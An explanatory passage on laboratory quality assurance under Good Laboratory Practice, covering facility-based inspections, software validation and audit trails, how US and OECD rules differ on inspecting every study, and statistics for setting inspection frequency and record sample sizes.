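Two departments may prepare their samples differently but weigh chemicals on the same balance, use the same freezer and calculate results with the same software. An inspector who watches one batch of samples sees only the equipment the technician uses that day. QA therefore examines the shared parts of the laboratory in a separate series of facility-based inspections, to check that they suit their purpose and that staff maintain them properly.

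### What the inspector looks at

The OECD lists 13 areas that these inspections may cover, from the laboratory's organisational structure to its archives. They have little in common until one asks what could go wrong in each:

| Kind of fault | Where QA looks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Equipment, calibration, computerised systems | A balance reads 5% too high |
| Spoiled or confused materials | Premises, test items, reagents, animals | A freezer warms up over a weekend and a test item breaks down |
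| Wrong instructions or unprepared people | Organisation, training, SOPs, the role of study directors | A work area still has version 3 of an SOP after management has approved version 4 |
| Missing or unreliable records | Raw data handling, computerised systems, archives | An analyst can delete a result without leaving a trace |
| Faults from outside | Suppliers and subcontractors | A calibration company issues certificates for weights it has not tested |

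Much of this work involves comparing a room with its records. In a cold store, the inspector can match the labels on the shelves to the stock log and read the temperature chart. If the chart shows that the store warmed up over a weekend, she can ask who received the alarm. To check training records, she might choose a technician she recently saw dosing rats and confirm that he was trained before he gave his first dose. If one study director is running 25 studies at once, she can also point that out, though management decides whether that is too many.

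Management chooses suppliers and subcontractors, and QA may help to assess them. If another company stores the laboratory's archives, QA should inspect that company periodically. The OECD also suggests that QA may monitor the transfer or destruction of archived material, which is sensible because the laboratory cannot recover a study file once it is destroyed.

### How one balance can affect many studies

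Suppose someone knocks a balance, and from then on it reads 105 mg when it holds 100 mg. A technician who needs 100 mg of a powder adds it until the display reads 100 mg, which gives her about 95 mg. She records 100 mg, the amount in the study plan. A study-based inspector standing beside her sees her carefully following the plan, using a balance whose calibration label is still in date.

Chemical analysis of the dose may not reveal the error. The analyst compares the dose with a standard, a solution whose strength he calculates from the weight of chemical he used. If he weighed it on the same balance, the standard is also about 5% too weak, so the dose appears correct. He would find the error only if he had weighed the standard on another balance.

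An error in a balance matters more in some studies than in others. If the balance overstates every rat's liver weight by 5%, the percentage difference between treated and control rats stays the same. But if a laboratory reports that rats tolerated 100 mg/kg when they received 95 mg/kg, it has overstated the dose that it showed to be harmless.

In a facility-based inspection, the inspector examines whether the laboratory's own checks would catch a fault in a balance, rather than calibrating the balance herself. For example, a weekly check with a 200 g weight is weak evidence of how accurately the balance weighs 100 mg. She can also ask whether the reference weights have current certificates and what staff did after the last failed check.

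If a balance passed its check on 1 March and failed on 1 April, every weighing made on it between those dates is in doubt. The laboratory can limit the search to the affected studies if staff recorded which balance they used. Otherwise it may have to question every weighing made in the room that month.

### Validating software and controlling changes

The OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016), document No. 17 in its GLP series, covers computerised systems ranging from a balance to the database in which a laboratory tracks its samples and results. A stand-alone balance needs far less checking than the database.

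A software fault can spread even further than a faulty balance. Suppose a laboratory uses one spreadsheet template to calculate dose volumes in all its rat studies. While tidying the template, someone accidentally makes the formula use the previous week's body weights. The technicians give exactly the volumes on their sheets, but young rats grow quickly, so most receive too little. The OECD treats a template with its own formulas as software that the laboratory has developed, so showing that the spreadsheet program works is not enough.

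Before using such a system, the laboratory has to validate it by showing that it is fit for its intended purpose. Management is responsible for validation. The laboratory first writes down what users need the system to do and sets acceptance criteria. It then tests the system against those criteria and keeps the evidence. It may validate a system retrospectively only if the system's use has changed or the system has since become relevant to GLP. For simple commercial equipment, a shorter procedure called qualification may be enough. Custom-built systems carry the highest inherent risk because they have not been used elsewhere.

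QA can inspect a validation by following one requirement through the file. If the users asked for a warning whenever a rat loses more than 20% of its weight in a week, the inspector looks for a test in which someone entered such a loss, and for its result. This reveals more than checking that the file has all its signatures, because even a thick file can omit the calculation most studies depend on.

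Validation applies to the system as it was when tested, and software changes often. Under change control, staff assess, approve, test and record each change. The OECD expects the laboratory to know a system's configuration at any time and to be able to trace every study result to the configuration that produced it. Even automatic security updates should come under change or configuration control.

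The inspector can check this by selecting an update from the change log and looking for the assessment and tests behind it. She can also start at the computer and compare its current version and settings with the last approved record. Only the second check would expose the tidied spreadsheet, because nobody logged that change.

Inspections also need to cover the links between systems. The OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021), document No. 22, advises understanding how data flow through the laboratory before deciding which controls to apply. An inspector might follow a single body weight from the balance into the database, then into the dose calculation and finally into a table in the report. If the connection between the balance and the database drops a decimal point, the error will affect every study that uses that connection.

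### Access rights and audit trails

An analyst with administrator rights could switch off the audit trail, which records deletions, and delete an unwelcome result. The OECD therefore says that nobody with a potential interest in the data should have administrator rights, and that people working on a study should not be able to change the audit trail settings. The laboratory should also review users' rights at least once a year. The inspector can compare the list of accounts with the staff list to find people who have left or who still have the rights of an earlier job.

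Separating these roles is difficult in a small laboratory where only one chemist understands the software. The Japan Society of Quality Assurance (JSQA) asked GLP laboratories and QA organisations in several countries how they handle such problems, and published 63 responses. In JSQA's *Results of the Survey* (2026), one French respondent reports checking whether the software administrator took part in the study and, if so, how this was justified. The check cannot prevent misuse, but QA can use it to decide whose entries to examine most closely.

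QA inspects an audit trail's entries and its settings separately. The entries for one study belong with that study's raw data. The settings affect all studies, so a facility-based inspection should establish whether the audit trail is on, whether it records what it should and who can alter it.

According to JSQA, QA staff most often review audit trails during study-based inspections, followed by facility-based and then process-based ones. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some divide the work as described here. Their methods vary a good deal. One British respondent examines about 10% of the runs on an instrument, one German respondent searches for keywords such as "delete", and another had not checked audit trails.

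Most respondents had some equipment without an audit trail, and most of those had no plans to replace it, often citing the cost or the lack of a suitable product. Many kept a handwritten log of who used the equipment and when, and restricted access to the data. Restricting access is the stronger safeguard, because someone who deletes a result can also leave it out of the log.

Even a perfect audit trail protects only the record. OECD document No. 22, translated into German by the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) as *Integrität von GLP-Daten* (2023), distinguishes the integrity of data from their scientific quality, which integrity controls cannot guarantee. If the knocked balance sent its readings to a secure database, the wrong weights would be preserved unchanged.

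### Read-only access and specialist inspectors

When records exist only in a computerised system, QA staff should have direct, read-only access to them during study inspections. An inspector given printouts sees only what someone chose to print. She would not know if an analyst had run a sample three times and printed only the most convenient result. A Korean respondent to the JSQA survey looks specifically for analyses that staff ran but did not include in the study's raw data. Read-only access also protects the inspector from later accusations of altering the data.

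QA staff who can open a system may still be unable to interpret it. The Korean respondent worried that QA might lack the technical expertise to investigate analytical instruments fully, and a German respondent said audit trails were complex and often impossible to review without the laboratory's help.

The OECD allows the laboratory to delegate checks on validation, operation and maintenance to specialists, including outside experts, system administrators and system owners. Delegating to administrators or owners needs some care. A system owner is responsible for the system's availability, support and security, so an owner who also judges its GLP compliance is inspecting his own work. He can show QA where the settings are and explain them, but an outside expert or the owner of an unrelated system is better placed to judge them.

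The laboratory may also rent software or storage from another company. The supplier does not have to follow GLP, but it needs a documented quality system that management, with QA's input, has found acceptable. The OECD has since issued separate papers on cloud computing and IT security, listed under 2023 and 2024 in BfR's *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice*.

### How often to inspect

The UK GLPMA expects QA to inspect all areas of the laboratory and all basic GLP systems about every 12 months. The OECD sets no interval and allows a documented risk assessment to determine the frequency, nature and extent of inspections. For example, an activity may be treated as low risk after several inspection cycles without compliance problems, but low-risk areas still need inspection.

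These positions conflict less than they may seem to. A British laboratory can visit every area once a year but vary the depth, spending an hour in a chemical store that has had no problems for five years and three days on a new database. It can also return to the database after six months. A laboratory elsewhere might choose to inspect the store every two years, but it would have to justify that choice to its own authority.

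If a fault begins at a random time between annual inspections and nobody else notices it, QA will find it after six months on average, and sometimes only after nearly a year. The laboratory therefore depends on routine checks, such as regular weighings of a reference weight, to catch most faults. QA contributes mainly by making sure that those checks take place and would detect a fault.

As with process-based inspections, a change in the laboratory can require an earlier visit. If the laboratory moves its balances to a room beside a lift a month after their annual inspection, QA should ask about vibration before the next inspection is due.

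### Who answers the findings

QA reports the results of a facility-based inspection to management, which is usually best placed to get faults corrected. A study director cannot normally buy a balance for the whole laboratory, change the contract with a calibration company or withdraw an SOP that other studies use.

Study directors, not management, decide what a fault means for their studies, so the OECD expects the laboratory to inform all study directors promptly of the outcome of every facility-based inspection. Management would take the knocked balance out of use and identify the studies that had used it since its last successful check. The director of a feeding study might then have to correct the reported doses, while the director of a melting-point study might conclude that a 5% error in the amount of powder made no difference.

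Studies that take place at several sites are an exception. A site that carries out one part of the work does not have to send its facility-based inspection reports to the study director unless the findings could compromise that part of the study. The study director can still ask about them.

### Where facility-based inspection stops

A sound facility does not show that staff carried out a particular study correctly. A well-trained technician with an accurate balance and an up-to-date SOP may still take the wrong bottle from the shelf on day 40, and the inspector may last have visited the room eight months earlier. In a study's QA statement, the UK GLPMA asks for only a general note that facility-based inspections take place and how often, whereas QA must include every study-based inspection.

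The boundary with process-based inspection is less clear, and authorities describe it differently. The OECD's list for facility-based inspections includes the management of test items and the general process of conducting studies. The UK GLPMA has no such list and refers more broadly to general facilities and activities. Receiving test items could fit either type. It is a repetitive process, since staff log, label and store deliveries in much the same way several times a week, but it also relies on a storeroom and stock log that every study depends on.

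QA should specify in its SOPs which type of inspection covers such cases, because the choice affects how often QA inspects an activity and what it observes. If QA moves the receipt of test items from a quarterly process-based inspection to an annual facility-based one, it may check the stock log only once a year and never watch anyone label a bottle.

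## Whether a study may go without its own experimental inspection

Authorities disagree about whether QA may leave some studies without their own inspection. Sending an inspector to every study may seem wasteful if QA already inspects the laboratory's recurring processes and shared systems on a schedule.

In its 2022 guidance, the OECD accepts that process-based inspections of very frequent work may leave some studies with no individual inspection of their experimental phases. It adds that some monitoring authorities, which it does not name, require QA to inspect part of the experimental work of every study and do not accept process-based inspections as a substitute. The UK GLPMA allows a routine and repetitive type of study to rely on a process-based programme, while the United States takes the stricter position that every study needs its own experimental inspection.

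A comparison by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that the basic rules differ in their wording. Under the OECD Principles, QA conducts inspections to determine whether all studies comply with GLP. Under the US rules in the comparison, QA must inspect each study "at intervals adequate to assure the integrity of the study". The US Environmental Protection Agency uses almost the same words. A laboratory can draw conclusions about all its studies from a sample, but the US wording requires it to inspect every study.

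### How the US rule developed

FDA proposed its GLP rules in 1976, after its inspectors had found problems so severe that the agency could not rely on many of the affected studies. The final rule, published on 22 December in the Federal Register (1978), required QA to inspect each phase of a study periodically, and to inspect studies longer than six months every three months. It set no fixed interval for shorter studies.

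Nine comments on the draft had asked FDA to let QA choose studies or phases at random, which would reduce QA's workload. FDA refused. It accepted that random sampling can work where people repeat similar or identical procedures, but considered safety studies and the people conducting them too varied for one study to represent another. QA therefore had to observe each critical operation at least once in every study, and to observe continuing work, such as diet preparation, more than once.

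FDA also insisted on direct observation. It preferred the word "inspect" to "audit" because a laboratory might take an audit to mean only a detailed review of records. When some commenters suggested licensing laboratories instead of requiring QA, FDA replied that licensing could not replace monitoring each ongoing study.

Within eight months, FDA had relaxed its position on short studies. It answered questions from its May 1979 briefings in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979). For studies shorter than four weeks, the report allowed QA to choose at random which experimental phases to inspect, provided that it covered every critical phase over a series of studies. QA had to justify the sampling in an SOP and use a statistical design capable of revealing GLP deviations.

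For longer studies, FDA still expected QA to inspect each phase at least once, and it listed 12 phases for a typical feeding study. One questioner asked whether QA could inspect a representative cross-section, since the same people carried out the critical operations in all of the laboratory's studies, using essentially similar procedures. FDA said no and referred the questioner to its advice on short studies.

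The industry was concerned about cost. The same report cites the president of a large contract laboratory, who said that the price of a long-term rat study had risen in three years from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000. He blamed GLP as a whole for half of the increase, and FDA had no estimate of its own.

FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981) added that the study director and participating scientists should designate critical phases together with QA and management. Its answers on QA did not address short studies or sampling again. In April of that year, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, had petitioned FDA for relief from frequent inspections of routine phases. FDA replied in November that laboratories might have interpreted the rule too strictly, and that QA did not need to inspect every phase of a study. This reply is hard to reconcile with FDA's 1979 advice.

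FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) described the exchange and proposed to rewrite the rule. Experience had made the agency less worried about laboratories in general. Of the inspection reports it had evaluated since 1976, 72% showed few or no substantial deviations and 4% showed major ones.

The final version, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), removed the three-month interval and the duty to inspect each phase. Some commenters had asked FDA to go further and accept inspections of some short studies as evidence that similar studies from the same period complied. This was close to what the OECD now calls process-based inspection. FDA again refused, convinced that only vigorous inspection of each study would detect problems. It advised that QA must inspect every study, however short, at least once while the work is in progress, and should cover all phases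 across a series of studies.

| Source | Phases | Short studies | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, 1978 | Observe each critical operation at least once per study | No fixed interval if under six months | Refused for phases and for final reports |
| FDA, 1979 | Inspect each phase at least once | If under four weeks, cover the critical phases over a series | Random choice of phases allowed if under four weeks |
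| FDA, 1981 | Scientists, QA and management designate the critical ones together | No new advice | No new advice |
| FDA, 1987 | Cover all phases across a series | Inspect every study in progress at least once | One study may not stand in for another |

FDA still publishes the 1979 answers as guidance. They are compatible with the 1987 rule if QA samples the phases of short studies but visits every study.

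In August 2016 FDA proposed further changes in *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), which would require laboratories to have a complete quality system. According to its cost analysis, FDA intended to include wording consistent with some OECD and other guidelines, but this would not necessarily have aligned FDA and OECD requirements on inspections. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes to Modify Good Laboratory Practice Regulations, Broaden Application and Authority* states that QA would have to send senior managers periodic reports on each study, so the individual study would remain central to QA's work. A laboratory planning a study for the US should check the current text of section 58.35, which governs QA, rather than rely on the proposal.

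### A bacterial mutation test under a general plan

The disagreement matters most for short tests that a laboratory performs many times a year, such as the bacterial mutation test. A technician mixes a chemical with bacteria that have lost the ability to make an amino acid they need, then spreads the mixture on plates that contain very little of that amino acid. Only bacteria that regain the ability through a mutation can grow into visible colonies. If the treated plates have clearly more colonies than the control plates, the chemical probably causes mutations. Some plates also receive a liver extract, because the liver can convert a harmless chemical into a harmful one. The plates incubate for two or three days, and the experimental work may take less than a week.

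Testing one chemical on five bacterial strains, at five concentrations plus two controls, takes 210 plates if each combination is run on three plates with the liver extract and three without. Nearly all the method stays the same from one chemical to the next, so the laboratory can put the strains, incubation time and counting method in a general study plan. A supplement for each chemical gives the identity of the test item, how staff will apply it, the study director, the sponsor and the dates. The supplement needs only the study director's dated signature, and the two documents together form the study plan.

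The OECD allows the same arrangement for the report. The general report describes the method, while the supplement contains the results, the study director's statement of GLP compliance and the QA statement. As with the plan, QA checks every supplement but inspects the general text only at intervals that depend on the risk.

This division makes sense because the general text stays the same until someone revises it, so an inspector who rereads it for 150 tests a year will probably find little after the first few readings. New mistakes are more likely to appear in the supplements. QA should read each supplement alongside the general plan, because each can look correct on its own even when the two conflict. For example, if the general plan specifies water for the control plates and the supplement dissolves the chemical in another solvent, the study director will not know whether the chemical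 or the solvent caused any extra colonies. QA should also check the general report ahead of schedule when the method changes. If the laboratory lengthens the incubation from 48 to 72 hours and nobody corrects the text, every later report will describe the test wrongly.

An inspector who has checked a study's documents may still have to watch the test. In a laboratory that performs 150 tests a year, a British QA department might follow one complete test each month. Under the FDA's approach, it would have to inspect all 150, though not necessarily in separate visits. If a technician treats plates for three chemicals in one morning, an inspector can check each test against its own plan in a single visit. The OECD's definition of a study-based inspection also allows one inspection to cover more than one study.

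Since 1987, FDA has allowed a laboratory to test several substances at the same time under one "umbrella" protocol, and it gives mutation testing as an example. A laboratory that tests ten chemicals this way could argue that the tests form one study and need only one inspection under the US rule. QA might then see the work on one chemical and not on the other nine, as it might under a process-based programme.

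### Whether process-based inspections are enough

FDA's 1978 objection, that operations and staff vary too much between studies, is weak for a bacterial mutation test that the same four technicians perform every week under one SOP. But each study tests a different chemical. A volatile chemical may evaporate before it has affected the bacteria, and one that leaves solid particles on the plates may make an automatic colony counter miscount.

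QA can deal with many of these cases by reading the supplement before the work begins. If the supplement shows that the chemical is volatile, QA can send an inspector to that test, as it would for any unusual test item. This does not work if the supplement omits the property that makes the chemical difficult.

Supporters of process-based inspections can also cite FDA's 1987 argument that thoroughly examining the staff, equipment, SOPs and records behind a phase achieves more than looking superficially at the same phase in a series of studies. FDA used this argument to justify leaving out phases, not whole studies. But an inspector who has to visit 150 tests may well give most of them a superficial look. QA could reduce this problem by making a few visits long and the rest short.

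For isolated mistakes, the number of observations matters more than how QA distributes them. Suppose a laboratory runs 150 tests with five phases each, and a technician makes a mistake in one phase of one test. If QA watches one randomly chosen phase of every test, it has a 20% chance of watching the phase with the mistake. Following 30 randomly chosen tests from start to finish takes the same number of observations and gives the same chance. If QA follows only 12 complete tests, the chance falls to 8%. Process-based inspection saves time mainly by letting QA watch less work, which is acceptable if the laboratory has other ways to catch isolated mistakes.

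The main objection to omitting this inspection is that nobody from QA will have observed the study on which a regulator relies. The regulator has to decide whether one chemical is safe, and a well-conducted test of another chemical is only indirect evidence that this one was tested properly. Inspecting the study itself lets someone independent confirm that staff used the right test item and followed the right plan. Staff may also take more care if they know QA will visit every study.

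Even so, the visit may cover only a small part of the test. An inspector who watches a technician treat the plates learns nothing about how another technician counts the colonies two days later. A regulator who sees an inspection date in the report could easily assume that QA saw more than it did.

An individual visit is also less useful for correcting faults in a short test. FDA favoured periodic inspections in 1978 partly because they may leave time for corrective action. That helps in a 90-day rat study, but the incubation in a bacterial test may be over before the study director has answered the inspector's report. The director can repeat the test within days, but only if somebody has noticed the fault, and a process-based programme may not reveal it until several more tests are complete.

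For short, standardised tests, process-based inspections seem sufficient if QA reads every supplement in advance and visits the unusual cases. FDA rejected the idea in 1987, citing its conviction that each study needs inspection. It did not cite a comparison of error rates under the two approaches. The case for relying on process-based inspections is much weaker for long animal studies, which differ more from one another and are hard to repeat.

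A laboratory with customers in several countries may have little choice but to inspect every study. In 1981, FDA confirmed that a sponsor who commissions a study abroad must tell the foreign laboratory that it has to comply with US GLP. For a British laboratory with such a sponsor, one short inspection of each study is a fairly cheap way to avoid a dispute.

### What the QA statement must disclose

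The QA statement in the final report shows the regulator how QA covered the study. FDA introduced the statement in 1978 to document that QA had followed the study until the report was complete. The OECD expects the statement to show that QA coverage, including process-based and facility-based inspections, was adequate, and warns that authorities may reject a study if the statement is incomplete.

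Under the UK GLPMA guidance, two bacterial mutation tests with experimental work from 5 to 9 May might have these entries:

| Subject | Test with its own inspection | Test covered by process-based inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Number and title | Number and title |
| Experimental work | Treatment of plates: inspected 5 May, reported 6 May | Treatment of plates: inspected 14 April, reported 15 April. Colony counting: inspected 20 May, reported 21 May |
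| Process-based programme | General note that routine inspections also took place | Note that the programme is risk-based, if it is |
| Facility | General note giving the frequency of inspections | General note giving the frequency of inspections |
| Final report | Inspected 2 June, reported 3 June | Inspected 2 June, reported 3 June |
| Confirmation | The report reflects the raw data; signed and dated | The report reflects the raw data; signed and dated |

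The statement for the first test is adequate only if the inspection of 5 May covered every activity that QA considered key. If the colony counting also needed to be inspected, QA would have to list that inspection too.

A careful reader can tell from the second statement that QA did not watch this test, because both inspections took place outside its experimental dates. A sentence saying so would be clearer, but the British guidance does not require one.

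US rules require more inspection of individual studies but less disclosure. The statement has to give only the dates of the inspections and the dates QA reported its findings. In 1984 FDA proposed adding the phases inspected and the number of inspections, but it received 11 comments against the idea, mostly because of the extra paperwork. FDA dropped the idea in 1987 because QA's own records already contain the information, and FDA's inspectors can ask to see the dates and phases in them. Someone who has only the report would know that QA visited on 5 May, but not whether it watched the plates being treated or the bottles being labelled.

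The OECD recommends that QA sign the QA statement only if it can support the study director's claim to GLP compliance. The laboratory must correct any finding that could jeopardise that compliance before QA signs. In the UK, the QA statement should be in place before the study director signs the compliance statement.

### Why QA inspects every final report

The authorities agree that process-based inspections cannot replace the inspection of a final report. In 1978, FDA rejected a suggestion that QA review only a random sample of reports. In 1979, FDA required QA to review every report, even for studies shorter than four weeks, but allowed QA to trace a random sample of the results within each one. The OECD's 2022 guidance takes the same position.

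Each test produces new results, however routine the work. Suppose an analyst accidentally swaps the colony counts from the control plates with those from the plates at the highest concentration. The report may then show no increase in mutations, and a harmful chemical may appear safe. QA could watch a dozen other tests without learning of this error, but can find it by comparing this test's report with its raw data.

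If a study has no experimental inspection of its own, QA may not examine its raw data until the work is finished and can no longer be observed. If a technician treated the wrong plates but recorded what the plan required, QA may find no sign of the error.

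## Setting how often to inspect and how many records to check

QA cannot watch every procedure or read every record of a long study, so it has to decide how often to inspect each activity and how many records to check. GLP guidance helps with ranking the activities by risk, but the laboratory has to set the numbers itself.

The ranking method comes from the UK GLP Monitoring Authority's 2015 guidance, which the EU GLP Working Group and the OECD later adapted. None of the three gives a formula for converting a risk level into a number of inspections.

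### Listing and judging the risks

The laboratory first lists every area, system and activity that the studies use or depend on, since QA might need to inspect any of them. The guidance calls this list the "inspection universe". If the list omits a freezer that one department bought last month, nobody will assess the risk of it failing.

For each item, the laboratory asks what could go wrong and judges three things:

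- **Probability:** how likely the fault is.
- **Detectability:** whether anyone would notice it.
- **Impact:** what it would do to the data and to GLP compliance.

The British and European texts define risk by probability and impact, and cover detection only under the laboratory's controls. The OECD made detectability part of the definition, which gives more weight to faults that leave no trace. Dropping a blood sample and giving a rat its neighbour's dose may be equally rare and equally harmful to a study, but the dosing error ranks as the higher risk because it is easier to miss.

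The evidence for these judgements includes earlier QA findings, deviations, errors that quality control caught, and the causes staff identified for them. An activity may have few recorded errors only because nobody checks it.

Management must ensure that the assessment takes place and must approve the result. QA then decides how often to inspect each process and must document its reasons. This gives managers some influence over how closely QA watches their laboratory, so the documentation is useful. A government inspector can use it to see whether QA reduced an activity to one visit a year because the activity had a good record or because QA was short of staff.

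### Counting the controls that already exist

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the laboratory accounts for its existing controls. The areas where it is highest are likely to need the most frequent inspections. The OECD gives the example of specimen tubes. If a technician identifies each tube by eye before analysis, a result can be recorded under the wrong animal's number. A second person's check makes this error easier to detect. A validated barcode reader makes the error less likely to occur, so QA can spend less effort on that step.

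Suppose a laboratory handles 20,000 tubes a year and a technician working alone misidentifies one in 500, or 40 a year. If a colleague's check catches 80% of these errors, eight remain. If a barcode reader instead reduces the error rate to one in 10,000, two errors occur, even without the colleague's check.

The reader also changes what QA should look at. If someone puts the wrong label on a tube, the reader will assign the result to the wrong animal every time. QA can spend less time watching tubes pass the reader, but it should watch staff apply the labels and include the reader's validation in its facility-based inspections.

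A control lowers the risk only if people carry it out properly. If a second technician signs for 200 tubes in two minutes, they can hardly have checked them, but the laboratory still counts the check as a control. QA should therefore inspect a control before using it as a reason to inspect something else less often. The UK GLP Monitoring Authority adds that whoever does a quality control check should understand the work and not have generated the data.

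### Setting the frequency and revising it

The laboratory from the earlier examples might reach these decisions:

| Activity | Possible fault | Existing control | Residual risk | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying plasma tubes | A result goes to the wrong rat | Validated barcode reader | Low | Once a year |
| Mixing thawed plasma | Results are too low | Control samples that staff prepare in the same way | Medium | Twice a quarter |
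| Dosing rats by stomach tube | A rat receives the wrong volume | None that would reveal a wrong volume recorded as correct | High | In every 90-day study |
| Sampling blood for hormones | Staff take samples at different times of day | Staff record the times | High while the work is new | In every study |

Instead of rating faults in words, some laboratories may prefer to score probability, impact and difficulty of detection from 1 to 3 and multiply the scores. The result looks more exact than it is. A common, trivial and obvious fault scores 3 × 1 × 1, and a rare, obvious fault that would ruin a study scores 1 × 3 × 1. Both come to 3, but few study directors would regard them as equal. A laboratory that uses scores should therefore have a separate rule for faults with the highest impact.

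Authorities also leave narrower questions about frequency open. In 1981, FDA declined to set a calibration interval for balances, explaining that equipment and workloads vary too much. It asked only that laboratories calibrate often enough to ensure valid data.

After each round of inspections, the laboratory reviews its assessment. The British guidance recommends tracking the number, type and frequency of deviations and inspection findings, along with changes in the laboratory. QA then inspects some activities more often and others less.

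The usual reason for inspecting an activity less often is a run of inspections without a finding. How much evidence such a run provides is a statistical question that the guidance does not cover. The calculations below use ordinary statistics and are not GLP requirements.

### How many checks it takes to find a fault

If a fault is present on a proportion *p* of occasions and QA checks *n* occasions at random, the chance that no check finds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the inspector always recognises the fault when it is present. For example, if technicians skip a step on 5% of occasions, one check has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and two checks have about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of both missing it.

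The formula gives the number of checks that QA needs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once:

| Share of occasions with the fault | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For uncommon faults, dividing 3 by the share of occasions on which the fault occurs gives nearly the same number of checks. If the inspector recognises the fault only half the time, QA needs about twice as many checks. For a fault that occurs on 5% of occasions, that means 119 checks instead of 59.

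Few QA departments can watch any activity 59 times. An inspector who visits sample preparation eight times a year has about a one-in-three chance each year of seeing a fault that occurs 5% of the time, and she would need more than seven years to make 59 visits. But she might compare 59 recorded body weights with the final report in an afternoon. Random sampling is therefore more practical for records than for visits, as long as the fault shows in the records.

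The same formula shows that a short run of clean inspections is weak evidence of a low fault rate. If staff made a mistake on 26% of occasions, ten random inspections would still all be clean about one time in 20. Ten clean inspections therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the fault rate. The true rate may well be zero, but the inspections alone cannot rule out a rate of one in four. Thirty clean inspections lower the bound to about 10%.

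In 1979, FDA allowed random sampling of phases in short studies but did not specify how common a deviation the sample should detect, or with what probability. A laboratory must choose both figures before calculating a sample size, and should record them in the SOP with the reasons. Without these figures, an inspector cannot judge whether a plan to check 30 records per study is adequate.

### Small sets of records

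The formula above assumes a very large number of occasions. If QA checks records from a limited set without repeats, each clean record slightly raises the chance that the next one is faulty. If *D* of the *N* records are faulty, the chance of missing them all is (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) and so on, with one factor for each record that QA checks.

If 5% of the records are faulty, QA needs these samples for at least a 95% chance of finding one of them:

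| Records in the set | Faulty records | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 60 | 3 | 38 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 58 |

A fixed percentage is a poor rule because the number of records needed hardly grows once the set is large. Checking 10% of a set of 20 means reading only two records, which would probably miss a single faulty one. In a set of 2,000, it means reading 200 records, more than three times as many as necessary for this purpose.

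The OECD allows a laboratory with a lot of raw data to set either a minimum percentage of records to check or a minimum sample size. The laboratory's rules should explain how QA selects the records, whether at random or not, and what QA does when it finds an error.

Sampling is a poor way to find a single wrong record. If one of 2,000 records is wrong, checking 58 at random gives about a 3% chance of finding it. Where an error in one number, such as the dose at which the first rat died, could change a study's conclusion, QA should check that number directly rather than rely on the sample to include it.

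### Records from the same batch

Mistakes often occur together. If a technician sets up an instrument wrongly for a batch of 30 results, all 30 may be wrong, and an inspector who has checked one learns little from the other 29. Checking 300 records can therefore give an inspector much less information than checking 300 independent ones would.

Statisticians use a within-batch correlation to measure how alike records from the same batch are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than records from different batches, and 1 if each batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* records from each batch and a correlation of *r*, QA divides the total number of records checked by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* to estimate how many independent records would provide the same amount of information.

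Suppose an inspector checks 300 records in ten batches of 30, and the correlation is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the 300 records carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If all 300 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 14%, compared with about 1% if the records were independent.

The inspector can learn more from the same number of records by drawing them from more batches. Three records from each of 100 batches give about as much information as 150 independent records, which is nearly eight times as much as 300 records from ten batches give. However, finding 100 batches takes longer than finding ten, and a laboratory may not have that many.

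A laboratory rarely knows the correlation in advance, but past errors give some indication. If most of last year's wrong results came from a few bad batches, QA should sample many batches. If they were mostly isolated typing errors, it matters less where the records come from.

### How long a lasting fault goes unnoticed

The formulas so far apply to faults that come and go. Other faults, such as a wrong setting in a centrifuge program, continue until someone corrects them. Inspecting more often shortens the time these faults can affect studies.

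Suppose QA inspects at a regular interval *T*, a fault starts at a random time, and each inspection has a chance *d* of finding it. On average, the first inspection comes *T*/2 after the fault starts. QA needs 1/*d* inspections on average to find the fault, which adds 1/*d* − 1 intervals. The mean time to detection is therefore *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

With an inspection every three months and a 50% chance of finding the fault each time, the mean is 4.5 months. If ten new studies a month use the process, about 45 will have used it while it was faulty. The laboratory can reduce that number by inspecting more often or more thoroughly:

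| Interval | Chance of finding the fault at each inspection | Mean time to detection | Studies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months | 45 |
| 1.5 months | 50% | 2.25 months | About 23 |
| 3 months | 75% | 2.5 months | 25 |
| 3 months | 100% | 1.5 months | 15 |

Raising the chance from 50% to 75% achieves nearly as much as doubling the number of inspections, and it may cost less. For the centrifuge, this might only require the inspector to compare the program with the SOP, in addition to watching the technician press the button.

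Some delays are much longer than the mean. In the first programme, one fault in eight goes undetected through three inspections in a row and so lasts at least nine months.

These figures may be too optimistic, because they are correct only if each inspection has an independent chance of finding the fault. A 50% chance could instead mean that the inspector always notices half of all faults and never notices the others, perhaps because her checklist doesn't mention the centrifuge program. She would still miss those faults if she inspected more often. A colleague with a different background might find them on the first visit, which is a good reason for QA to rotate its inspectors.

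### Military sampling plans in report audits

Armies and manufacturers developed sampling rules long before GLP. Cook's *Military Standard 105* (2022) traces the best-known American rules to research at Bell Labs in the 1930s and dates their first edition to the Second World War. PharmTech, a trade magazine for drug manufacturers, dates the industry's use of sampling plans to 1942.

In the last edition of the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an inspector takes a random sample from a lot, a group of similar items made under much the same conditions. She accepts the lot if the sample contains no more defective items than the plan allows. The sample size and the limit depend on the size of the lot and on the "acceptable quality level", the highest average defect rate that still counts as satisfactory.

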